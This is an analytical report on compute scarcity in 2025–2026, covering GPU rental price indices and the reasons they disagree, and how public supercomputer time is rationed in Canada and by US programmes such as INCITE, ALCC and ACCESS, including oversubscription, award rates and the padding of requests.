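EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rents for four Nvidia chips on 28 November but does not name the index they come from. The A100 price below is a marketplace average from Akash Network (2026) for 3 November. The last column shows each chip's dense FP16 operations per hour divided by its rent.

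| Chip | Rent, dollars per hour | FP16 speed, trillion operations/s | FP16 operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.49 | 312 | 0.75 × 10^18 |
| H100 | 2.95 | 989 | 1.21 × 10^18 |
| H200 | 6.88 | 989 | 0.52 × 10^18 |
| B200 | 9.52 | 2,250 | 0.85 × 10^18 |
| B300 | 10.85 | 2,250 | 0.75 × 10^18 |

At these rental prices, the H100, on sale since 2023, offers 62% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B300. For programs that can use 4-bit numbers, the B300 offers nearly twice as many operations per dollar as an H100 running in FP8.

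The H200 rents for 2.3 times as much as the H100, although both have the same arithmetic speed. The H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80) and faster access to it. Customers are evidently paying for the better memory, so FLOP per rental dollar is a poor guide to what many of them get for their money.

B300 rents are uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites another tracker, Liquid Compute, which put US rents at $7.19 in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At $7.19, the B300 would offer nearly as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100.

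Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that B200 rents rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April on an index from the data company Ornn. The November figure of $9.52 may come from a different index, so it can't simply be added to the same series.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) covers a longer period, using posted prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for a group that includes the A100, H100 and H200. Much of the increase for the newest chips may come from the expensive B200 and B300 joining the listings later in the period. Of the four chips in that group, only AMD's MI300X was widely available in October 2024.

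### Why the indices disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of the hourly price of renting an H100 GPU, both from the same week in October. The first, $2.74, is based on completed rentals at neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda whose main business is renting out GPUs) and gives larger rentals more weight. The second, $3.53, is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers.

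Weighting alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose three providers advertise H100s at $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50 an hour. The median is $3.50 however much each one rents out. If the cheapest provider rents out 70% of the hours, the next 20% and the most expensive 10%, the average hour costs $2.90. Large customers also negotiate discounts that advertised rates don't include.

The price an index reports depends even more on which providers it covers. In September 2026, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), the neocloud RunPod listed H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 an hour, while Amazon and Microsoft charged nearly $7.

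The main indices differ in what they collect:

| Index | Input |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers, checked against transactions |
| Silicon Data | Listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces, with hyperscalers in a separate index |
| Ornn | Completed transactions only |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | On-demand listings from 15 providers, without hyperscalers |
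| Platts | Daily assessments of on-demand and interruptible rentals in the US |

Most of the publishers also have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to investors and arranges some rentals itself. The trading firms DRW and Jump Trading back Silicon Data, whose index the exchange operator CME plans to use for futures, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes a similar plan for Ornn's index. Ornn also sells protection against a fall in the value of used chips, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto. That fund belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose widely repeated figures on rising rents come from Ornn. Platts belongs to S&P Global Energy, which sells price data for many commodities and launched its GPU assessments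 only in December 2026.

Rules that protect a rental price index from bad data and manipulation can also make it slower to reflect real price changes. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) drops any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmits it only once its price is within 30% of the median of the others. If one provider raised its price by more than 33% in a real shortage, the index would exclude the increase until other providers raised theirs.

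In May 2026, two indexes of H100 rental prices showed different trends. Ornn's rose to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. News reports of falling GPU rents relied on Ornn's index. Silicon Data's head of research saw no dramatic swings, although he was commenting on a competitor.

Year-to-date figures also conflict, in this case probably because one set is mislabelled. Asianet Newsable, citing a16z's October post, reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian article on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54% for those chips, and 9% for the A100. But a16z gave exactly that range, 9% to 143%, for how far rents stood above a six-year depreciation line. That line is the level rents would have reached had they fallen steadily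 over a chip's assumed life.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. The Russian article puts H100 rents about 23% below their January level at one point in the first quarter, so the October rent, 35% above January's, was about 75% above that low. Digital Citizen reports a far smaller increase for the B200, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Ornn's early March price was less than half Digital Citizen's January figure, so the two prices can't be for the same kind of rental.

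### Customers who could not rent

A shortage shows up in availability when sellers turn customers away instead of raising prices. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them.

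In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored the availability of spot instances in one Amazon region for six days in March 2026. Spot instances are spare machines that Amazon rents at a discount and can take back at short notice. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, and B200s were never available. Spot capacity is what remains after customers paying full price have taken what they want, so it runs out first, and its absence is weak evidence of how many of those customers could not get machines.

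Discounted list prices do not show this. *Spotlight* (2026) collected prices from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026 and found an average of $10.08 an hour for on-demand H100s and $2.87 for spot.

Sellers used their bargaining power to change the terms. Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised prices 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. He also quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "very tough trades" over projects the company wasn't pursuing because it lacked compute.

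Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) gives further examples. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free up computing power for its main services. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, hit their usage caps sooner than they expected, and the company called the shortage a top priority. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned in November 2025 that compute was limiting growth.

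Some of these cases are better evidence of unmet demand than others. A company that charges a flat monthly fee needs usage caps even when chips are plentiful, because heavy users cost it more without paying more. Cutting Sora shows that OpenAI expected to get more value from those chips elsewhere, which could be true of any weak product. Friar's statement is stronger evidence because it concerns projects the company wanted to pursue but didn't have the chips for, although executives seeking investment also have a reason to stress unmet demand.

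Unfilled cloud orders also need careful interpretation as a sign of demand. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, with payments reaching $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. The total equals about 39 months of payments at the full rate. Most of it would count as an unfilled order even if every chip arrived on time, so a large backlog partly reflects long contracts. The commitment may not be firm either, since Musk has said that either side can end the agreements.

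### Whether high rents mean lasting scarcity

The last shortage ended quickly. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that in 2023 the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 and speculators hoarded chips. Cheah describes how the shortage became a glut. AI start-ups signed contracts of three to five years, often paying at least half in advance, and then waited months for delivery, sometimes six or more. By the time the chips arrived, many start-ups had given up training their own models and were adapting free ones, which takes far fewer chips. They resold the computing time they no longer needed, and could accept almost any price because they had already paid for it.

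Some of this behaviour returned in 2026. Renters held on to on-demand chips because they feared they wouldn't get them back, and AI companies renewed the contracts on their old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips off the market. If many of these customers reserved more than they needed, part of the shortage would disappear as soon as they felt confident they could get chips later.

Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia argues in Broadband Breakfast that demand is high because people are using the chips. As evidence, the article cites a rise from 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March 2026. The first figure should almost certainly be 6 billion, which OpenAI reported for its developer service that October. Growth would then be 2.5-fold in five months instead of 2,500-fold, which is still fast enough to put pressure on supply. Hoarding can't easily explain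 this usage, because idle chips produce no tokens.

Another objection is that suppliers are paying for part of the demand. If a chip maker supports the companies that buy its chips, their orders can exceed what users will pay for. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a sceptical commentary, reports that Nvidia had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds in November 2026, down from $36 billion. That is a little over 25% of Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter, so these commitments can't account for most chip sales. They could matter more in the rental market, where neoclouds are the main sellers. Supplier money lowers rents there by helping neoclouds install more chips, but it raises rents if the supplier or a company it funds is also renting the chips.

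A late launch of the next chip generation could have contributed to high rents, but it would not alone explain why they rose while supply was growing. Before late 2025, most analysts expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.7-fold a year, it increased by about half over the same period.

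Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a reason why old chips might keep their value after Rubin arrives. The cheapest suitable downloadable model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and companies can run such models on older hardware. But Ornn calculates running costs as if the rented chips were always busy, and its business of insuring chip values depends on old chips retaining some value.

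By late 2026 the market had begun to ease in places. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. According to Sen, SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers from $15–15.50 to $10–12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered those H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price of $6.53.

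Part of the fall may be due to a US rule in November that restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. According to a Goldman Sachs note cited by Freedom Bunker, an unusual number of installed B300s then came up for sale, creating a temporary glut. In China, where Nvidia can't legally sell the chip, B300 rents rose nearly 10% from mid-November, and resellers asked about $3 million for an eight-chip server, enough to rent the same server in the US for about six years.

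Musk says rents are rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but he was also asking other companies to rent him GB300s that were already running. If he is right, indices that mostly record small rentals could show falling prices while AI developers still struggle to find enough chips in one place.

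Contract lengths may indicate what sellers expect. A provider certain that rents would keep rising would prefer short contracts, so that it could charge more at each renewal. CoreWeave's move to a three-year minimum is consistent with a concern that high prices might not last. The company could also have wanted better loan terms, which lenders give to providers whose customers have committed for years.

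## How public supercomputer time is awarded, and how far requests exceed supply

Researchers usually pay nothing for time on public supercomputers, so prices can't balance supply and demand as they do in the rental market. Instead, committees ration the time by rejecting some requests and reducing others. In Canada's national competition for 2025, requests for GPU time were 2.3 times the available supply, while requests for time on central processors (CPUs) were 0.7 times the supply. INCITE, the main programme for two of the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, granted about half of the computing time applicants requested for 2026.

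### From call to grant

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada and its regional partners run the country's national research computers. The Alliance publishes what researchers request and receive each year, so its competition is a good example of how computer time is awarded.

The process begins with a call for proposals. The latest Canadian deadline was 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. NERSC, a computing centre of the US Department of Energy, closed its 2026 call on 6 October 2025 for an allocation year that ends on 19 January 2027, so applicants had to estimate their needs up to 15 months in advance.

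Canadian applicants state how much computing their project needs, in core-years for CPUs (one core-year is one processor core for one year) and, since 2024, in RGU-years for GPUs. RGU stands for "reference GPU unit", and a faster GPU counts as more units. Applicants must request at least 200 core-years or 25 RGU-years. Anyone with an account can run jobs without an award, but at lower priority and with no guaranteed amount.

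Technical staff then check that the machine suits the project and has the right software, that the program runs efficiently on many processors, and that the amount requested is reasonable. Separately, more than 100 volunteer experts from Canadian universities review the science, in ten committees covering fields from astronomy to the humanities. They score each project out of 5, based on its scientific quality and feasibility, whether it needs the computing requested, and whether it is likely to use it efficiently.

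Some projects skip the scientific review because they already have a multi-year award or qualify for a fast track. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* limits multi-year awards for shared research platforms to three years and requires an annual review.

Next, the Alliance scales the requests down. For CPUs it uses a formula of the form

grant = request × f(score, size of request)

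where f is zero for projects below a minimum score. The minimum was 2.1 in 2025, and the average score was 3.9. Across all the CPU time requested, f averaged 0.43 in 2024 and 0.85 in 2025. For GPUs, the Alliance also considers the applicant's technical justification and past GPU use, the research area and the size of the group.

The resulting award lasts a year and raises the priority of the project's jobs in the queue.

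INCITE relies more on selection. According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre that runs the Frontier supercomputer, panels of international experts assess the proposals by discipline in a four-month review. The computing centres check whether each project is technically ready, and an awards committee makes the final choice. The programme is open to researchers anywhere in the world, including those at companies, and sets aside 10% of the time for people within ten years of their doctorate.

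### Oversubscription ratio and award rate

Two ratios describe how scarce computing time is:

oversubscription ratio = time requested / time available

award rate = time granted / time requested

The oversubscription ratio shows whether the machines could meet every request. The award rate shows how much of their requests applicants received. The two are linked by a third quantity, the share of capacity that the programme grants:

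award rate = share of capacity granted / oversubscription ratio

If a programme grants all its capacity and requests are twice that capacity, the award rate is 50%. If it reserves a fifth of that capacity for other users, the award rate falls to 40%, although the oversubscription ratio is unchanged.

Canada's five main clusters show how far the ratios can diverge. These are the results for 2025, calculated from the Alliance's figures:

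| Cluster | CPU oversubscription ratio | CPU award rate | GPU oversubscription ratio | GPU award rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narval | 1.27 | 89% | 4.59 | 22% |
| Rorqual | 0.89 | 83% | 2.42 | 33% |
| Trillium | 0.71 | 88% | 1.29 | 34% |
| Fir | 0.67 | 81% | 2.23 | 31% |
| Nibi | 0.41 | 82% | 2.06 | 36% |

Narval was the only cluster where CPU requests exceeded capacity, yet its applicants received the largest share of what they requested. The Alliance granted 113% of Narval's CPU capacity, which can work if some projects don't use their full award. On Nibi, applicants requested less than half the CPU capacity and still received only 82% of their requests.

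Trillium's GPU cluster also had unused capacity. It could have met 78% of the GPU time requested, but applicants received 34% of what they requested, and more than half of the capacity remained unallocated. A low award rate can therefore reflect reviewers' doubts about the requests or a decision to leave capacity for users without awards, as well as a shortage of machines.

### Canada's CPU shortage

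The CPU records go back to 2016. The amounts below are in core-years.

| Year | Capacity | Requested | Granted | Oversubscription ratio | Award rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 155,952 | 237,862 | 128,463 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 2017 | 182,760 | 255,638 | 148,100 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 2018 | 211,020 | 284,347 | 158,612 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 2019 | 201,320 | 390,352 | 157,262 | 1.9 | 40% |
| 2020 | 232,704 | 455,892 | 181,502 | 2.0 | 40% |
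| 2021 | 232,704 | 468,498 | 188,925 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 2022 | 293,312 | 436,780 | 234,275 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 2023 | 263,326 | 460,346 | 216,164 | 1.7 | 47% |
| 2024 | 232,560 | 444,810 | 189,102 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 2025 | 700,192 | 491,353 | 416,260 | 0.7 | 85% |

Requests nearly doubled between 2016 and 2020, then stayed between about 437,000 and 491,000 core-years. Because demand had levelled off, a single large purchase could end the shortage. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* describes a C$225 million programme to replace the national systems by spring 2025. CPU capacity tripled while requests rose only 10%, and the award rate doubled.

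In 2025, the Alliance had enough CPUs to grant every request in full, but it still applied a milder form of its scaling formula. Applicants received 75,000 fewer core-years than they requested, while 284,000 core-years remained unallocated.

These figures leave out some demand from 2024 onward, when the Alliance raised the minimum request to reduce the number of applications. Researchers who needed less than the new minimum had to compete for unreserved time instead. Applications fell from 707 to 670 in 2024 but recovered to 702 in 2025, so the effect was probably modest, and the excluded requests were small.

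The 2024 awards also provided somewhat less computing time than the table suggests, because the Alliance counted an award of 100 cores as 100 core-years even if the cluster was due to shut down for a month during the upgrade.

### Canada's GPU shortage

The GPU record is in GPU-years up to 2024, when the Alliance introduced the RGU. The table gives 2024 in both units.

| Year and unit | Capacity | Requested | Granted | Oversubscription ratio | Award rate |
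|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, GPU-years | 373 | 1,357 | 269 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 2017, GPU-years | 1,420 | 2,790 | 1,047 | 2.0 | 38% |
| 2018, GPU-years | 976 | 4,092 | 840 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 2019, GPU-years | 1,664 | 6,555 | 1,331 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 2020, GPU-years | 2,552 | 12,885 | 1,936 | 5.0 | 15% |
| 2021, GPU-years | 2,610 | 9,980 | 2,187 | 3.8 | 22% |
| 2022, GPU-years | 3,062 | 9,070 | 2,161 | 3.0 | 24% |
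| 2023, GPU-years | 2,569 | 9,826 | 2,012 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 2024, GPU-years | 2,416 | 8,947 | 1,935 | 3.7 | 22% |
| 2024, RGU-years | 6,164 | 23,990 | 5,022 | 3.9 | 21% |
| 2025, RGU-years | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 2.3 | 31% |

(The summary of the 2024 report gives a capacity of 4,237 RGU-years. That is probably an error, because awards would then have exceeded capacity by 19%, and the 2025 report repeats the higher figure.)

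From 2016 to 2024, the number of GPUs grew 6.5-fold and requests grew 6.6-fold, so the award rate was about the same at the end as at the beginning.

The 2025 upgrade tripled both CPU and GPU capacity. GPU requests rose 83%, so the ratio of requested to available GPU time fell from 3.9 to 2.3. The Alliance granted 70% of its GPU capacity, down from 81% in 2024, and the award rate rose to 31%. If it had granted 81% again, the rate would have risen to 36%. Even granting all available GPU time would have covered only 44% of the GPU time requested.

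Part of the rise in requests may come from the unit of measurement, because an applicant who asks for the same number of GPUs, but of a faster model, requests more RGU-years. In 2024 the average requested GPU counted as 2.7 units. If that average had risen to 4.9 in 2025, faster models alone would explain the whole increase in requests. The Alliance's 2025 figures don't include a count of GPUs, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of faster models from the effect of requests for more GPUs.

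A similar improvement in 2017 didn't last. Capacity nearly quadrupled that year while requests doubled, which raised the award rate from 20% to 38%. In 2018 the rate fell back to 21%, as requests rose another 47% and capacity shrank by almost a third. If capacity had stayed the same and the same share of it had been granted, the 2018 award rate would have been about 30%, so the growth in requests explains roughly half of the fall.

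New GPUs could increase requests because researchers who had not thought it worth applying may do so once their chances improve, and because faster machines make larger projects practical. Applicants may also ask for more than they need, which the Alliance regards as common for GPUs. How much more hardware would be enough depends on how much each of these contributes, which can't be determined from the totals alone.

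### INCITE's awards for 2026

INCITE distributes up to 60% of the time on three US supercomputers: Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora and Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory. All three get most of their speed from GPUs. The programme publishes a fact sheet for each project, and adding up the awards by machine gives the following totals:

| Machine | Awards | Node-hours granted | Share of total |
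|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 51 | 37,599,205 | 54% |
| Aurora | 36 | 29,338,000 | 42% |
| Polaris | 16 | 2,659,000 | 4% |
| Total | 103 | 69,596,205 | 100% |

Awards outnumber projects because many projects received time on two or three machines. The number of projects is slightly uncertain, since OLCF's announcement gives 75 and the index of INCITE's fact sheets has 78 entries. The table covers 76 of them, including one for 210,000 Polaris node-hours that appears in the announcement. Adding the other two would raise the total by less than 3% if they were of average size.

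INCITE awarded about 49% of the more than 141 million node-hours that applicants requested, or 51% if two more awards of average size are counted. Because it gives out roughly its whole share of the machines each year, requests were about twice the time available. The programme publishes requests only as a combined total, so the award rate can't be calculated for each machine, and Frontier and Aurora could have been oversubscribed to very different degrees.

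INCITE's committee appears to reject many projects and cut the successful ones relatively little. It received 143 proposals and accepted a little over half. The average request was 986,000 node-hours and the average award was 916,000, or 7% less. The cuts would have been deeper if the successful applicants had asked for more than average. Canada's programme, by contrast, aims to share shortages among all applicants. Two programmes that award the same share of the time requested can therefore affect researchers very differently, because one may give every project half of its request while the other gives half of the projects their full request.

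Published guidance also influences how much time applicants request. In its call for proposals for 2027, INCITE suggests awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, and asks applicants who want more to explain why and consult the programme's managers. Only two of the 2026 awards exceeded 2 million node-hours on one machine. AuroraGPT, a language model for science, received 3 million on Aurora, and a project to simulate exploding stars received 2.45 million.

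### Whether competition for INCITE time has increased

Competition between projects has become tougher. For 2024, INCITE received 108 proposals for more than 103.5 million node-hours and accepted 75, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023). The success rate was 69%, compared with 52% to 55% for 2026, depending on the number of projects. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of proposals rose by 32% and the time requested by 36%.

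It is less clear that computing time has become scarcer, because the supply also grew. The 2024 round was the first to include Aurora. Of the nine researchers whose awards HPCwire highlighted that year, five also received time for 2026. Their combined awards rose 57%, from 2.55 million to about 4 million node-hours. Researchers who win repeatedly aren't typical, but the increase suggests that the programme had considerably more time to award. The oversubscription ratio may therefore have stayed level or fallen while the chance of winning an award declined.

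Researchers whom INCITE rejects can apply for time on the same machines through another Department of Energy programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. That programme receives 10% to 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, and on NERSC's Perlmutter, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Adding the two programmes' requests together could therefore count the same project twice.

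### Why node-hours are not equal

INCITE's totals combine node-hours from machines whose nodes run at different speeds. Polaris has 560 nodes and a peak speed of 44 quadrillion FP64 operations per second, or about 79 trillion per node. Frontier has roughly 9,400 nodes and a peak of 2 quintillion, or about 213 trillion per node. At peak speed, a Frontier node does as much in an hour as a Polaris node does in 2.7 hours.

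How much more computing a Frontier node-hour provides than a Polaris node-hour depends on the number format. Nodes on both machines have four GPUs, each rated at 383 trillion FP16 operations per second on Frontier and 312 trillion on Polaris, so for 16-bit work a Frontier node-hour is worth only about 1.2 Polaris node-hours. A simulation that needs FP64 gains far more from moving to Frontier than an AI model trained in 16-bit arithmetic does.

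This has little effect on the 2026 total, because Polaris accounts for only 4% of the node-hours. It matters more for comparisons over time, because a centre that replaces a machine with one that has fewer but faster nodes may have fewer node-hours to grant even though it can do more computation.

Even large awards equal only a short time on the whole machine. One million node-hours would occupy all of Frontier for a little over four days. AuroraGPT's 3 million Aurora node-hours equal about 18 million GPU-hours, since each Aurora node has six GPUs. Training xAI's Grok 4 would have taken about 144 million H100-hours at full speed, eight times as many.

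### GPUs and CPUs compared by cost

A core-year and an RGU-year can't be compared directly, but the Alliance publishes an average cost for each. In 2025 a core-year cost C$109.67 and an RGU-year C$1,167.07, including equipment and operations. Applying these rates to the competition's totals puts CPUs and GPUs on the same scale:

| 2025, C$ million | CPUs | GPUs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 76.8 | 22.7 | 99.5 |
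| Requested | 53.9 | 51.2 | 105.1 |
| Granted | 45.7 | 16.0 | 61.6 |

Canada's shortage in 2025 was largely a mismatch between the kinds of machine it had and the kinds researchers wanted. Total capacity was within 6% of total requests. Researchers requested almost equal values of CPU and GPU time, but the country had more than three times as much CPU capacity as GPU capacity by value.

A different mix of hardware might still not have met every request. The rates are averages across old and new machines, and new GPUs may cost more or less per unit than the average. GPU requests might also have grown further if more GPUs had been available, as they did after earlier expansions. Still, the comparison shows that total national spending on research computing can hide a severe shortage of one kind of processor.

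Unlike requests for GPUs, Canadian requests for storage in 2025 were below capacity, at 68%, as were requests for virtual processors on the national cloud systems, at 34%.

### AI and simulation

The Alliance reports that demand for GPUs for AI has risen considerably, but its annual statistics don't break down GPU requests by research field. Many simulations also run on GPUs, so the total includes both kinds of work and doesn't measure how much AI contributes to the GPU shortage.

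By a rough count from INCITE's project fact sheets, eight of the 2026 projects have training an AI model as their main purpose. They include AuroraGPT and models of medical records, genomes, proteins and turbulence. Together the eight received 7.8 million node-hours, or 11% of the total, and about two-fifths of those hours went to AuroraGPT. Their share was 17% on Aurora and 7% on Frontier.

Most of INCITE's GPU time therefore still goes to projects whose main work is simulation, such as modelling fusion plasmas, new materials and the early universe. The programme doesn't describe rejected projects, so the split among applicants could be different. A committee that favoured simulation would make the same pattern of awards even if half of the requests had been for AI.

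AI also creates new demand for simulation, which makes the two uses hard to separate. One project led by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received 600,000 Frontier node-hours to run more than a million simulations of turbulence in fusion devices. Researchers will use the results to train an AI model that predicts the turbulence much faster. Each simulation takes about 60 times as much computation as the simpler ones used to train earlier models. Another project received 1.2 million Aurora node-hours to calculate the rates of chemical reactions, partly because existing databases are too small and inaccurate to train good AI models. Counting only the time spent on training would miss both projects, although AI is a large part of the reason for running them.

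## How well requests measure what researchers need

Requests for supercomputer time are a rough measure of need and can be too high or too low. Writing an application takes a lot of work, so some researchers who need computing never apply. Those who do apply have a reason to ask for too much, because requesting twice as much time takes no extra work.

### Why applicants ask for more than they need

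Suppose two projects each need 100 units of time on a machine that has 120. The programme cuts both requests by the same percentage so that they fit.

| A requests | B requests | Award rate | A receives | B receives | Oversubscription ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 100 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 30% | 60 | 60 | 3.3 |

If A doubles its request, A receives more and B receives less. If B then doubles its request too, both return to their original allocations, but the oversubscription ratio has doubled although their needs haven't changed. To receive all 100 units, each would have to request five times as much as the other, so requests would keep rising until something other than the scaling rule stopped them.

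Real programmes discourage padding, as Canada does by reviewing whether each request is reasonable. Figures from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada show no runaway escalation in CPU requests, which grew by an average of 4% after years in which applicants received less than half of what they requested and by 15% after more generous years. If padding alone drove the growth, requests would have grown faster after the deeper cuts. However, there are only nine year-to-year changes to compare, and deep cuts may also have discouraged some people from applying.

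Even honest applicants can badly misjudge how much computing time they need, because a program's running time is hard to predict. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how fast GPUs common in universities train well-known AI models. For the Pythia family of language models, estimates based on datasheet speeds were too optimistic by a factor of six. Tuning the software made training 4.3 times as fast on average. One Pythia model would take 41 days on four A100s with default settings and 18 with the best settings. An applicant who planned around the default settings would request 164 GPU-days for a job that could take 72.

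### Unused and reclaimed awards

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that applicants "in most cases" over-request and underuse GPUs, and it urges researchers to try the GPUs and consult its staff before applying. This is the administrators' general judgement, not a measured rate. They report underuse even though applicants received only 31% of the GPU time they requested for 2025. A project that received this average share and left some of it unused had requested more than three times what it used.

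GPU requests were 2.3 times capacity, so padding could explain the whole shortage only if about 56% of the requested time was unnecessary.

In the United States, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) takes back part of the time that slow projects haven't used. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out the rule for the current year:

| Date | Share of award used | Share of unused balance removed |
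|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10–25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25–50% | 25% |

A project awarded 1 million node-hours that has used 50,000 by November loses a quarter of the remaining 950,000, or 237,500. If it has used 100,000 in total by March, it loses half of what is left, another 331,250. Together, the reductions remove 57% of the original award. insideHPC reports that the lost hours go to other projects.

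The rule affects only projects that are well behind. According to NERSC, the ALCC year runs from July to June, so a project working at a steady pace would have used about a third of its award by November and two-thirds by March. Project leaders can also request an exemption.

The programme has become stricter. In the 2024–25 year, ASCR made a single reduction in mid-January. The same thresholds now apply in November. The change suggests that slow use remained a problem, but the number of hours the programme recovers can't be worked out from the thresholds. A project may also use its hours slowly because it hired its programmer late, found errors in its code or spent weeks waiting in the queue, so slow use doesn't prove that the request was inflated.

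In 2022 NERSC let researchers use its new Perlmutter supercomputer for months without charging their allocations, so awards didn't limit how much projects could use. NERSC's *NUG Metrics 2022* describes the correlation between GPU awards and GPU use in that period as very loose, with some projects using more than their award and others less. This suggests that awards were a poor guide to how much individual projects would use, though that use wasn't a pure measure of need, because free time on a new machine encourages experiments.

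Britain's DiRAC service, which provides computing for theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology, also penalises underuse. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiRAC's credits expire every quarter, and that the service reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their time and large ones that use less than 80%. Such deadlines discourage padding, but they give researchers a reason to run unimportant jobs before their credits expire. Usage records can also hide padding, because they usually count reserved chips as used even when idle.

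### A programme with time to spare

In autumn 2024, ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), had more computing time than its applicants could justify. It approves small requests quickly and reviews the largest ones, in a tier called Maximize, in competitive rounds. ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025) reports that 58 lead researchers submitted 91 Maximize proposals that autumn and that 90 projects received time, on average 90% of what they requested.

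ACCESS applicants also have less reason to pad their requests. Someone who expects to receive 90% of a request needs to ask for only 11% more to make up for the cut, while a Canadian GPU applicant who expects 31% would have to ask for more than three times as much. Generous awards and realistic requests may therefore reinforce each other.

The 90% average covers both CPU and GPU requests, so GPUs could still have been in short supply. If 80 CPU projects had received 95% of their requests and ten GPU projects only 50%, the average would still have been 90%. The round awarded nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours and more than 4 million GPU-hours. The GPU total was modest, equal to about 460 GPUs running for a year. INCITE's award to AuroraGPT alone came to about four times as many GPU-hours.

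ACCESS has since introduced a system similar to pricing, in which projects receive credits and exchange them for time on particular machines. Since March 2025, the centres that run the machines have been able to change the exchange rates themselves, so they can require more credits for a busy machine and fewer for an underused one. This gives researchers who can use either a reason to choose the less busy one, and their choices show how much they value the faster or more popular machine.

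### Needs that never become requests

Canada's request totals leave out projects below the minimum request size, and also some larger users. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, many groups without an award use at least as much computing as the minimum request by running low-priority jobs on spare capacity.

Requests can also fall when a group finds computing elsewhere. For 2025, Canadian requests for virtual processors on the national cloud systems fell by about a fifth, mainly because large users, including two physics and astronomy projects, had added their own hardware, not because they needed less computing.

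Upper limits have a similar effect. ASCR does not review ALCC proposals above its maximum request, so researchers with larger projects have to scale them down or apply elsewhere.

The work of applying deters other researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that universities with proposal staff and lighter teaching loads can compete more easily for funding and computing. Researchers at R1 universities, the US category for the most research-intensive institutions, made up about 71% of users of the NSF's shared national machines from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These shares aren't direct evidence of unmet need elsewhere, since R1 universities probably employ most of the researchers who do large computations.

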